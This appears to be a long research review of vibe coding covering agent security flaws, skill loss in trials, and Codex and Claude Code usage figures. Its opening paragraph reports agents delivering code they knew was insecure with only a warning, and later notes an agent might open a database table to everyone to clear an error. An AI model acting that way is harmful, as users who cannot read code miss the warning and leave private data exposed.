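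In about a fifth of the runs in which a flaw came back, the agent mentioned the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. A professional might act on the warning, but someone who does not read code could easily miss it. Deng and colleagues recommend that agents block the work until they have dealt with such a risk.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents' mistakes in general. Agent code that someone has verified is nearly as good a basis for further work as human code. But agents asked to review code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code, and they built later work on mistakes they had not noticed. A review by a second agent is therefore not a safe substitute for a test with a known answer.

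Platform scanners have a different weakness. Palmer said that Lovable's scanner checked whether an app had a row-level security rule but not whether the rule was correct, so a rule that let everyone read everything would pass. He worked for a competitor, and Lovable may have improved the scanner since, but Crissy Field's results suggest that scanning has not solved the problem. Even a good scanner can't always identify private data, because a list of names might be a list of patients or a staff directory that the company wants to publish.

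Safer default settings may help more, because they protect people who never look at the settings. Abbi Labs, which sells security scans, reports that since 30 October 2026 Supabase no longer makes new database tables available to outside requests by default. Existing tables keep their old access, so the change does not protect apps that were already exposed. Crissy Field's data ends in September, too early to show any effect. An agent could also undo the protection by opening a table to everyone to clear an error message.

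None of these scanners would catch the office manager's wrong total, because it isn't a security flaw. An agent might guess that cancelled orders should not count, but the caterer may charge for late cancellations. She has to find out what the company owes for cancelled orders, add up by hand a month that includes at least one, and compare the result with the page.

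## 2026: what happens to programming skill and understanding

The office manager can check her page by adding up a month of lunch orders by hand, but she won't learn how it works that way. Relying on an agent could affect what people know about programming in three ways. Programmers who stop writing code may lose their skill, students who hand their exercises to an agent may never gain it, and anyone who accepts code without reading it may not understand their own program, however well they can program.

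An office manager who has never programmed has no programming skill to lose, but using an agent could keep her from learning. That depends on what she would have done without it. If she would have taken a programming course, she may have missed a chance to learn. If she would have used a shared spreadsheet, she has lost nothing and may even pick up a few technical terms. Most people like her are probably not trying to learn, as the survey by Fawzy and colleagues suggested.

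Like every other vibe coder, she doesn't understand her own program. This starts to matter when the page breaks in a way the agent can't fix.

### Are programmers losing skills they had?

Many programmers think their profession is losing skills because of AI, but the evidence is mostly opinion. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) analyzes online discussions in which developers describe this loss. One commenter points out that using AI well takes experience, which engineers used to get by working without it, and asks "how are we going to get new experienced engineers?" That worry is about beginners never gaining the skill, rather than experienced engineers losing it. People who post complaints about AI are also unlikely to be typical of programmers.

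*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports how programmers rated their work with and without AI on 26 items. Those with at least five years of experience rated work with AI lower on 22 items, and those with less experience did so on 14. The ratings don't show whether experienced programmers are noticing a real loss or simply prefer the way they learned to work, because nobody tested what the programmers could still do.

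To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same programmers without AI before and after a long period of using it. A search found no such study.

### Learning a new library with a chat assistant

There is much better evidence that AI can stop people from gaining a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial run through a research fellowship at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to use Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A library is a package of ready-made code, and Trio helps a program do other things while it waits for a slow job such as fetching a record.

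All the participants used Python at least once a week, and more than half had been coding for seven years or more, so none were beginners. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI on finding faults, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

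The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower, out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although it is closer to 15% of the total. The effect size was d = 0.738 (p = 0.01). If scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the people without AI did better than the average person with it.

People with AI were not significantly faster (p = 0.39), but the trial may understate how much time they saved. All of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time, and their times were capped at 35 minutes. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster. Participants without AI had got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main trial. The gap in quiz scores was also larger in the pilot (d = 1.7) than in the main trial, though estimates from such small samples are often exaggerated.

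The gap was widest on questions about finding faults and narrowest on questions about reading code. Screen recordings suggest this is because participants without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to work out what each one meant. They also ran into more errors specific to Trio, such as forgetting to wait for a slow job to finish, and the quiz covered those ideas. The breakdown by question type is less certain than the overall result because Shen and Tamkin had not planned it in advance.

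### Does it matter how people use the assistant?

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings to see what people did with the assistant, and sorted them into six patterns.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
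| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who asked for explanations or asked about concepts scored at least 65% on average, and people who left the coding or the debugging to the assistant scored below 40%. This doesn't show that anyone can learn from AI by asking it questions, because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who got the assistant but let participants choose how to use it. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious, or may have already known enough to ask a good question, and might have scored well however they used the assistant.

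The groups are also tiny. If one of the two people in the top row had scored 40 points lower, the average would have dropped from 86% to 66%. The table offers good ideas for an experiment in which researchers tell people how to use the assistant, but it shows only that certain habits and high scores went together.

Some participants typed out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took longer and scored about the same, which goes against the common advice to retype code.

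The trial is strong evidence that a programmer can finish a task with AI but learn less from it than they would have without AI. It covered only about an hour, though, and the people who used AI might catch up if they kept using Trio at work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less thought from the user, but they did not test an agent.

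The result does not apply directly to the office manager, because the participants without AI learned by struggling with Trio, and she would have given up long before that. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues closer to her situation. Consultants without a technical background could do more data science with AI, but they lost that ability when they lost access to AI. If that holds for vibe coding, the office manager can build booking pages only as long as she has an agent.

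### Students who did not recognise their own code

Agents seem to leave people with a poorer understanding of their own programs. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 computer science students building a small browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and must fill a whole row or column.

The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two tools, both based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a restricted chatbot that could not see the student's code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so the student still had to write or adapt the code. The researchers chose this chatbot over a ban on AI because study participants often break such bans. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, about 25% of the no-AI group used AI even after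 a warning.

Students had 50 minutes and did not know that a test would follow. Those with the agent finished sooner, and their games met more of the 15 requirements. Then everyone answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to look at it, apart from short extracts. The agent group did much worse (d above 0.80). The size of the gap depended on the question:

| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot |
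|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part of the code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give about 50% on the question about two extracts, so agent users could barely recognise their own code. That may not matter much, since people can understand a program without remembering the wording of code they didn't write. Not knowing what a part of the code is for is more serious. However, agent users were about as good at predicting how a change would affect the game. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people can understand how a program behaves without understanding its code. The second explanation, if correct, is mildly encouraging for people who know their programs only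 from using them.

With the agent, students who knew little about web programming built games as good as those of students who knew a lot, but they understood their code less. A teacher or employer who sees only a working page therefore can't tell whether its maker understands the code. The students judged their own understanding fairly well, and those who said they understood their code tended to score higher on the questions. The developers in METR's first trial, by contrast, badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. Even so, students in the agent group said they would rather use the agent again than the chatbot.

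### Why the agent group's small lead reverses

In the last part of the experiment, students had 20 minutes to extend their games without the agent, and everyone now used the restricted chatbot. They had to add a way to win by taking all four corners, colour the symbols and add a reset button.

The agent group did slightly better, by about 4 percentage points in one of the researchers' models. The 95% interval runs from 16 points worse to 24 points better, so the groups may not really have differed. Balepur and colleagues split this small lead into parts:

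lead = effect of better starting code + effect of weaker understanding + everything else

0.038 = 0.177 − 0.204 + 0.065

Agent users began with better games, which added about 18 points to their scores in the extension task, but they understood their code less, which lowered their scores by about 20 points. The remaining 6.5-point difference was far from statistically significant.

Controlling for initial accuracy means comparing students whose first games were equally good. This removes the 18 points that agent users gained from better starting code, which leaves them about 14 points behind (0.038 − 0.177 = −0.139).

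The comparison has a weakness, because students with equally good games may not have been equally good programmers before the study. The agent gave almost everyone a good game, including beginners. A student who got the same result with the restricted chatbot had to write most of the game herself, so she was probably more skilled already. Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this with a 12-question quiz on web programming, but such a short quiz can't measure every difference in skill. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence than the gap in understanding, which comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

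The overall result is arguably more relevant to someone deciding whether to use an agent, since they would also get the better starting code. On this small program, the better code roughly made up for the weaker understanding. A model newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, would probably produce a better first version and give people even less reason to look at the code.

### Repairing a program when the AI is gone

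*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports a harsher test. "Epistemic debt" is the gap between a program's complexity and its maker's understanding of it. The 78 participants, students and recent graduates of short coding courses, could write simple JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the toolkit they had to use.

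Participants had 90 minutes to build an app for choosing university courses. One group worked without AI, and another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely in Cursor. A third group used the same AI but had to explain each block of generated code before adding it to their project. A second model assessed each explanation and responded with guiding questions if it was too shallow. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass.

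Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and put a fault into each app. The app no longer waited for the database to confirm a course, so a course could appear on screen and then vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the fault.

| Group | Average score of the first version | Time to build it (minutes) | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 | 18 of 26 |
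| Free use of AI | 92% | 48 | 6 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 89% | 65 | 16 of 26 |

Most people who had used AI freely could not repair an app they had finished minutes earlier. Having to explain the code seems to have prevented most of this damage. It added about 16 minutes, but the people who had to do it still finished sooner than those without AI. Because Sankaranarayanan assigned the groups at random, this is better evidence that explanations help than the patterns in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

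But the test favoured the group that had to explain its code. The explanation screen asked how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the data the app keeps track of), and the fault was in that part of the code. Of those in this group who repaired it, 64% said they knew where to look only because of the explanations. The benefit might have been much smaller if the fault had been somewhere else. The group without AI is also hard to compare with the others, because its apps were less complete and probably had less code to search.

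The office manager could not pass such a test, with or without explanations, because it requires editing code by hand. If the software made her explain each block of code before accepting it, she might learn a little JavaScript, but she would more likely go back to the spreadsheet.

### What students do when they vibe code

In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), 19 students had an hour to build a budgeting app in Replit and were not required to read the code. Nine were taking an introductory programming course and ten an advanced one. Only 7% of their recorded actions involved reading or editing code or error logs, while 64% involved trying out the app. Part of the reason must be that Replit hides the code unless the user opens it.

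The students tested a lot, but only 2% of their interactions with the app involved unusual cases such as a negative amount or an empty field. Bookings that overlap without starting at the same time are the same kind of case, which suggests that students with some training might also have missed the office manager's original bug. But many were still struggling with basic features when the hour ended, so they may not have had time to test unusual cases.

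On average, 29% of an introductory student's prompts and 8% of an advanced student's were debugging requests with almost no useful detail, such as saying that something still did not work. One participant said that because the AI had done so much, "I had a lesser understanding of the codebase".

*Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-hour vibe coding event at a Brazilian university with 31 undergraduates from computing and other fields. Of the 27 who answered a survey at the end, 23 said they had learned about writing prompts and two said they had learned nothing new. One student described learning the names of parts of a web page, such as "footer". Vocabulary like this may be typical of what people learn from vibe coding, and it is useful because someone who knows the word "footer" can ask an agent to change the footer. But the researchers did not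 test the students, and only four of the 27 came from outside computing.

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) surveyed 33 students in Brazil who had just built applications with agents. Most were close to graduating, and 64% had already worked in software development, mainly as interns. Only 36% believed they could judge whether generated code was correct, while 61% believed they could write instructions that would get them the result they wanted. Most could not explain the code to a colleague (58%) or change it without the agent (55%).

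The assignment made the problem worse by giving pairs of students one week to produce at least 100,000 lines of code, far more than anyone could read in that time. The median student read 30% of the generated code before saving it. All three teams that reached the target did so with generated code that their applications never used. The students were also rating their own abilities, and some who doubted themselves might have done well in a test.

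Students who had read more of the code tended to say they knew it better. Writing more of the agent's instructions may not have had the same effect. The partner who had saved more of a pair's changes felt more strongly that the code was theirs, but did not report knowing it significantly better. The office manager may come to feel that she knows her page well because she has spent months asking for changes to it.

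### People without training over several months

A one-hour laboratory study can't show what a person learns from vibe coding every week for a year. A search found no studies that followed people without programming training for weeks or months and tested their knowledge of programming.

*LearnAI* (Qu, Buzaid and Zheng, 2026) describes a tutoring service at Monmouth University in the United States. Over two semesters of one-hour sessions, computer science students helped 35 students, teachers and office staff use AI to build 36 personal websites and more than 20 apps. A nursing teacher with no coding experience began with requests too vague for the tool to produce what she wanted. By her second session she had learned to write precise requirements and check the results, and she published a newsletter site with a staff login.

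Qu and colleagues interviewed five clients at least four months after their first session. One was a graduate student in education who could not code and had felt overwhelmed at first. After more than ten sessions, she could combine several tools, including Claude and a professional code editor, to make presentation slides on her own. Another, a departmental secretary, had worked out her own way to automate meeting notes with three AI tools.

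So people without training can remember how to direct AI tools months later and apply what they learned to new tasks, though how many do is unknown. Clients volunteered, the researchers picked the five for variety, and two of them were professors of computer science or software engineering. Only seven clients took a test both before and after their sessions, and the test covered AI use, not programming. Their average score rose from 82.5% to 89.9%, which is too little evidence that the sessions worked. Unlike most vibe coders, the clients also had a tutor beside them.

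### Is directing an agent enough?

Some in the industry think people lose nothing by not learning to code. Sankaranarayanan, who disagrees, sums up their view as "English is the new programming language". Programmers once wrote instructions close to those the machine carries out. Today most write in languages such as Python and never look at the resulting machine instructions. On this view, describing a program to an agent is the next step, and the skill worth having is knowing what to ask for and how to check the result.

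The comparison is only partly convincing. Python code specifies exactly what the program should do, so a programmer can read it to find out how the program handles cancelled orders. A request in English leaves many such decisions to the agent, and the office manager may not realize there were decisions to make.

There is some evidence that directing agents is a skill. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) cites a finding that experienced users of Claude succeed more often than newcomers, though people who kept failing may have stopped using it. When Thorgeirsson and colleagues hid the code from students, those who wrote better did better at vibe coding, and so did those with better results in computer science. Knowing how to program seems to help even people who never see the code, perhaps because they know what to ask for.

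The case for reading less code is strongest when a program has good tests. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents made a series of changes to the same software. When an agent's earlier changes still passed all the earlier tests, its code was as good a starting point for the next change as code by human developers. When the earlier changes had broken something, later agents rarely repaired it and were less likely to succeed at their own task. On this evidence, someone has to notice when a change breaks an old feature, but they can do so without reading the code.

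The experiments on skill also put people who rely on agents at a disadvantage, because they took the AI away before the test. The office manager would normally still have her agent when the page broke. None of these experiments compared how well people who understood their code and people who didn't could repair it with an agent's help. That comparison would be more relevant to her than a quiz, particularly if it included faults that an agent fails to fix on the first attempt.

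Until someone runs it, she is probably better off keeping a list of checks than learning JavaScript. She could write down ten things the page must do, such as rejecting a booking that overlaps another by half an hour, and test them all after every change.

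## 2026: who uses coding agents and how often they succeed

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far was a professional programmer or a student. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on the wider range of people who use their coding agents. Both companies sell the tools they describe, and outsiders can't check most of the figures.

### Weekly users of Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Most were developers. About 20%, or roughly a million people, were other knowledge workers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers.

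By August the weekly total was 20 million users, according to a post by the head of Codex cited in Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). Part of the increase may come from a change in what OpenAI counts. In July it announced combined totals for Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and internal figures obtained by CNBC also combined its coding and office agents.

Agents are still much less common than chatbots. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed OpenAI's usage records up to June 2026. Among people on individual plans who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex. The share was 17.3% on organisations' plans and close to 100% among OpenAI's staff.

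Use within a profession is also very uneven. Johnston and colleagues measured the share of text produced by OpenAI's tools for each person that came from Codex. This share averaged 1.9% among legal workers in their sample of organisations, but Codex produced 17.6% of the text for all legal workers combined, because the few who had adopted it used it heavily.

### Why non-developer users could grow 137-fold

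Between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold on individual plans and 189-fold in organisations, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Within OpenAI the number rose only 12-fold, probably because many employees outside engineering were already using Codex in August 2025.

These multiples are the number of users at the end divided by the number at the start, so a small starting number produces a large multiple. A tool that goes from 1,000 users to 137,000 has grown 137-fold, while one that goes from one million to two million has only doubled, even though it added more than seven times as many users.

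Johnston and colleagues report growth relative to August 2025 but not the number of people. About a million knowledge workers were using Codex in June, so if their number had grown about 150-fold, fewer than 7,000 would have been using it the previous August. This is only a rough estimate, because the two sources don't count exactly the same people. Johnston and colleagues worked from a 3% sample, which would have included about 200 of those 7,000 people, so few that chance alone could change the multiple noticeably.

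The low start makes sense because few people outside software would have tried Codex before its desktop app arrived in February 2026. Codex first ran only in a command-line window, where users type instructions as text.

How Johnston and colleagues sorted users may exaggerate the growth further. They labelled people by what they had mostly asked Codex to do in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. If they applied this rule literally, anyone who tried Codex in 2025 and had given up by May would have no label, and leaving those people out would make the starting number too small.

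The labels are an even bigger problem for studying vibe coding, because they are based on users' requests rather than their training. An automated classifier marked requests to write or fix code as developer activity, so the office manager would have counted as a developer if she had spent that month asking Codex to build her booking page. An engineer who used it mostly for memos would have counted as a knowledge worker.

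Johnston and colleagues checked the labels against the job titles of a small sample of employees. More than 90% of engineers were labeled developers, and more than 90% of sales staff were labeled knowledge workers. This suggests the labels are accurate for people doing their usual work, but it doesn't show whether they are accurate for someone who builds an app outside her job. The 137-fold rise therefore mainly describes people who use an agent for documents, data and personal tasks. Many untrained vibe coders may have been labeled developers.

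All of these figures come from OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*. Johnston and all five co-authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. Two of them also hold university posts and worked on the paper as paid contractors.

### What non-developers ask Codex to do

OpenAI reports that knowledge workers mainly use Codex to make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. Data analysis and research are among their fastest-growing uses. They also build small tools that would once have needed an engineer. This is the closest of these uses to vibe coding, but OpenAI does not say how common it is.

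At OpenAI, more than a quarter of Codex's output for staff in business functions was engineering or coding. This shows that people outside engineering will take on technical work when they have unlimited use of the tool, training, and the chance to ask questions of the people who make it, conditions that few workplaces offer.

Requests have also become larger. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request from a small sample of individual users, including developers. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Larger requests give people who can't read code much more to check at once.

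### Social scientists who write code for research

Quantitative social scientists fall between developers and people like the office manager, because many write code to analyse data but software is not their profession. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 of them in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had tried AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week.

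Economists (39%) and political scientists (25%) used coding agents far more than researchers in public health (6%) and education (4%). Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents, more than twice the rate of tenured professors. Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use agents as those with typically female names. This gap remained when Anthropic compared people in the same field and at the same career stage, and it was no smaller among those who had already tried AI.

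Anthropic recruited participants by offering access to a paid Claude plan, so the sample probably leans towards people curious about AI. But the survey covered only agents used from the command line, so it would have missed anyone who used one only through a desktop app.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), found that regular use had doubled to 40% by October. Anthropic also gave two free months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen researchers who had not yet adopted an agent. Of these, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The difference was modest, so price was apparently not the main obstacle for most of them. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers.

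### How many vibe coders have no training?

Gillespie (2026), in *34% of people shipping software using AI tools*, reports on a survey for Zapier, which sells software for connecting apps. The survey covered 818 US workers who had used AI in the past year to build or deploy a working tool for their job. Of these, 34%, or about 280 people, had never taken a college programming course or worked as a developer or engineer.

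This definition comes closer to measuring training than OpenAI's labels do, although someone who had spent years teaching herself to program would still count as having no background. The larger problem is that Zapier surveyed only people who had built something, so the 34% is the share of builders who had no training. The survey doesn't measure how many people without training try to build a tool or how many give up.

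The same applies to what these 280 people said about their tools. Of them, 54% said that most or all of their tools were still in use, and 56% had made something for customers or the public. These answers suggest that some of the software lasts and that much of it reaches strangers. But the survey could not include anyone whose only attempt had failed, and Zapier uses the results to advertise its products for connecting and securing such tools.

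Other figures depend just as much on whom a company asks. *How Businesses Are Using Vibe Coding and the Risks They Face*, a survey by the web hosting company 20i, found that 51% of vibe coders had little or no previous coding experience. "Little" experience may include a course that would have disqualified someone in Zapier's survey. Thorgeirsson and colleagues quote Replit's chief executive, who claims that 75% of the company's customers never write a line of code. Some of them presumably could but choose not to.

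The most often repeated figure is that 63% of vibe coders are not developers. It appears, for example, in Hostinger's *Vibe coding statistics*. It can be traced through a Product Hunt post, *the state of vibe coding 2025 key takeaways*, to a report by Vercel, which sells the vibe coding tool v0. Hermann and Messick announced the report on Vercel's site in *what you need to know about vibe coding*. A search found no explanation of whom Vercel counted or how it defined a developer. If it counted v0 users, the figure describes only one product's customers. Without a published method, there is no good reason to rely on it.

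Few surveys have asked the general public. All About Cookies' *Vibe Coding Statistics* reports that 57% of 1,000 US adults had heard of vibe coding and 13% had tried it. Base44, another company that sells a vibe coding tool, sponsored the survey. Together, these surveys suggest that people without training are a substantial minority of vibe coders, and perhaps a majority on some platforms, but nobody has a reliable count.

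### Which skills predicted success when students couldn't see the code?

Thorgeirsson and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested who gets good results from coding agents by having 100 university students build apps without seeing any code. Each student explored a working sample app, then had to reproduce it or add features by chatting with an agent. One app planned meals within a budget and nutritional limits. Another had deliberately meaningless labels, so that the model could not infer its purpose from a phrase such as "meal planner".

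A researcher who did not know the students' other scores graded every feature. The students also took a 12-question computer science test that used no particular programming language, wrote an essay explaining a technical idea to a non-expert, and took a short test of general reasoning.

Students' app scores correlated at 0.39 with their computer science skill and at 0.29 with their writing skill. Computer science skill accounted for about 15% of the variation in app scores (the square of the correlation), and the two skills together accounted for about 21%. Most of the variation came from other things, including chance and the strict time limits, which stopped several students when they were close to a correct solution.

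To separate programming knowledge from general reasoning ability, Thorgeirsson and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which estimate how closely two measures go together among people with the same reasoning score:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) ÷ √((1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²))

Here 1 is computer science, 2 is the app score and 3 is reasoning. Computer science correlated with reasoning at 0.417, and reasoning correlated with the app score at 0.352. The numerator is 0.386 − 0.417 × 0.352, or about 0.24. Dividing it by the denominator, about 0.85, gives 0.28.

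The link with computer science became weaker but remained significant. For writing, the same calculation gives 0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.39, so chance could explain the remaining link. Writing may still matter, because students who wrote better essays also tended to write better prompts, and students with better prompts built better apps.

The reasoning test was not very reliable, so controlling for it removes only part of the influence of reasoning, and some of the remaining 0.28 may still be due to general ability. Even with a reliable test, the study could not show that taking a computer science course makes someone better at vibe coding. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that such courses may teach people to break a problem into parts or give them useful vocabulary, but they did not test either idea.

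Practice with AI did not explain the advantage. Students who used language models more often tended to build slightly worse apps (r = −0.26), and their computer science scores were similar to other students'. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and weaker writers may turn to AI more often.

All 100 students in the study had passed an introductory computer science course and had used AI for programming tasks, so none of them was like the office manager. Leaving out people who know nothing about a subject usually makes a correlation smaller, so programming knowledge might matter more in the general population. The study used Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and newer models may be better at filling gaps in a vague request.

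### What Anthropic measured in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic has much more data on people outside software, but had to infer who they were. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The paper includes only sessions in which a person exchanged messages with the agent, and leaves out Claude Code running inside other companies' code editors or automated systems.

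Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, inferred each person's occupation from the transcripts, using file names, documents, vocabulary and the background information given to the agent. It was instructed not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who built a script to find missing clauses in contracts would count as a lawyer. The model found enough evidence to assign an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

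It also rated each person's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. An experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she specified exactly which rules a script should apply to the accounts and noticed when it mishandled an unusual case.

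The model then classified whether the person had achieved her goal. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work or the person's explicit confirmation. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as what code to write, and left the rest to Claude. A typical request from an expert led Claude to take 12 actions, such as editing a file or running a command, compared with about five for a novice.

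Success rates differed little between occupations. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Including partial successes, the rates were 89% and 88%. All ten of the largest occupational groups were within seven percentage points of the software group on verified success, and managers slightly exceeded it. Managers may benefit from practice in delegating, but they may also just be more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted.

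Expertise in the task made a larger difference. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value, month and broad type of occupation (software or other).

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80% to 81% |
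| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

"Trouble" means the transcript contained clear evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so working knowledge of the task seems to bring most of the benefit.

The abandonment rate may understate how often novices give up, because Anthropic counted a session as abandoned only if it failed and neither the user nor the AI had written any code. A novice who quit after the agent wrote 300 lines that did not work would not have counted. Novices' problems were also probably easier, since the average value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom to the top of the expertise scale.

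Many sessions end with a working result but no hard evidence of it, so a 15% rate of verified success doesn't mean that novices fail 85% of the time. Someone who has never heard of automated tests or commits is less likely to leave such evidence. The measure can also overstate success. The office manager's first booking page still accepted overlapping bookings, but it could have counted as a verified success if she had written that double bookings were now impossible and thanked Claude.

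### Less time spent fixing broken code

The share of sessions spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. This is consistent with agents making fewer mistakes or correcting more of them before the user notices. If so, the change should particularly help people who can't debug, such as those in Fawzy's survey who gave up when they couldn't understand the code.

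However, debugging's share of sessions could also have fallen because people used the agent for more things. If debugging sessions had stayed constant while all other sessions roughly doubled, the share would have dropped by about as much. This probably happened to some extent, because writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions, and deploying and running software grew from 14% to 21%.

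The figure also leaves out faults that nobody noticed, such as the office manager's wrong total for lunch orders.

### Does domain knowledge matter more than coding?

Anthropic concludes that domain expertise, rather than coding skill, makes people effective with an agent. Domain expertise here means understanding the problem, as an accountant understands accounts. Anthropic bases this conclusion on the small gap between software occupations and others, compared with the larger gap between novices and everyone else.

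The contrast is weaker than it looks because Anthropic grouped people by occupation rather than training, and many of those it put outside software may be able to program. A physicist may have written code for 20 years, and a marketing manager may have a computer science degree. If the model also misclassified some occupations, mixing engineers with other workers, the groups would look more alike than they are.

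The measure of expertise does not separate domain knowledge from coding skill either. An engineer who knows a project's code thoroughly and an accountant who knows accounting rules equally well both count as experts. Novices do worse, but some may do so because they know nothing about software. It is also unclear how the model would rate the office manager, who knows exactly how her colleagues book rooms but not what a database is.

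The same model also inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was what a person asked Claude to check, and one sign of success was that tests passed, so someone who asks for tests is more likely both to be rated highly for expertise and to produce the evidence for verified success. A smooth session may also make its user look more competent. These overlaps probably exaggerate the gap in verified success. They matter less for partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence, and novices were still 14 points behind on that measure.

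Anthropic checked parts of the method. Its records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had classified as creating or modifying code. Its classifiers also agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but two models can make the same mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't use human judgements as a reliable standard because many sessions are too long and complicated.

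Anthropic could not see whether people used the code after the sessions ended, threw it away or later found a serious fault. This may matter most for people without training, who are less likely to find faults before they finish.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since a tool that needs no coding background has many more potential customers. It published the exact instructions it gave the classifiers, so outside researchers could try them on public collections of sessions, but they can't repeat the analysis on Anthropic's own data.

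The evidence supports the claim that people in many occupations often get at least part of what they want from a coding agent when they understand the task. It doesn't show that knowing how to program makes little difference.

### Do the ETH Zurich results contradict Anthropic's?

In the ETH Zurich study, students who knew more computer science built better apps even though they never saw the code. This study and Anthropic's addressed different questions, which is why their conclusions can seem opposed.

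Thorgeirsson and colleagues showed every student the finished meal planner and told them which features they had not yet tried, so nobody had to work out what the app should do. This removed most of the advantage that a cook or a dietitian might have had. The study shows that computer science knowledge is associated with better results when people know equally well what they want, but not whether it matters more than knowledge of the app's subject.

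Claude Code's users, by contrast, chose their own tasks. A lawyer may ask for a simple script to search contracts, while an engineer works on a difficult change to a large system. If each picks something that seems manageable, they could succeed about equally often even if the engineer could do far more. Anthropic didn't adjust its published success rates by occupation for differences in task difficulty, and its estimate of each task's value, based on freelance prices, is too rough to correct for them.

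An experiment that gives everyone the same work avoids this difficulty. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data science tasks outside their skills, and gave a randomly chosen group ChatGPT and some training in using it. That group did better than the control group on three tasks but not as well as expert data scientists. AI did not make up for the lack of technical training in that trial, but the consultants used a chatbot, and an agent that runs and corrects its own code might reduce the gap.

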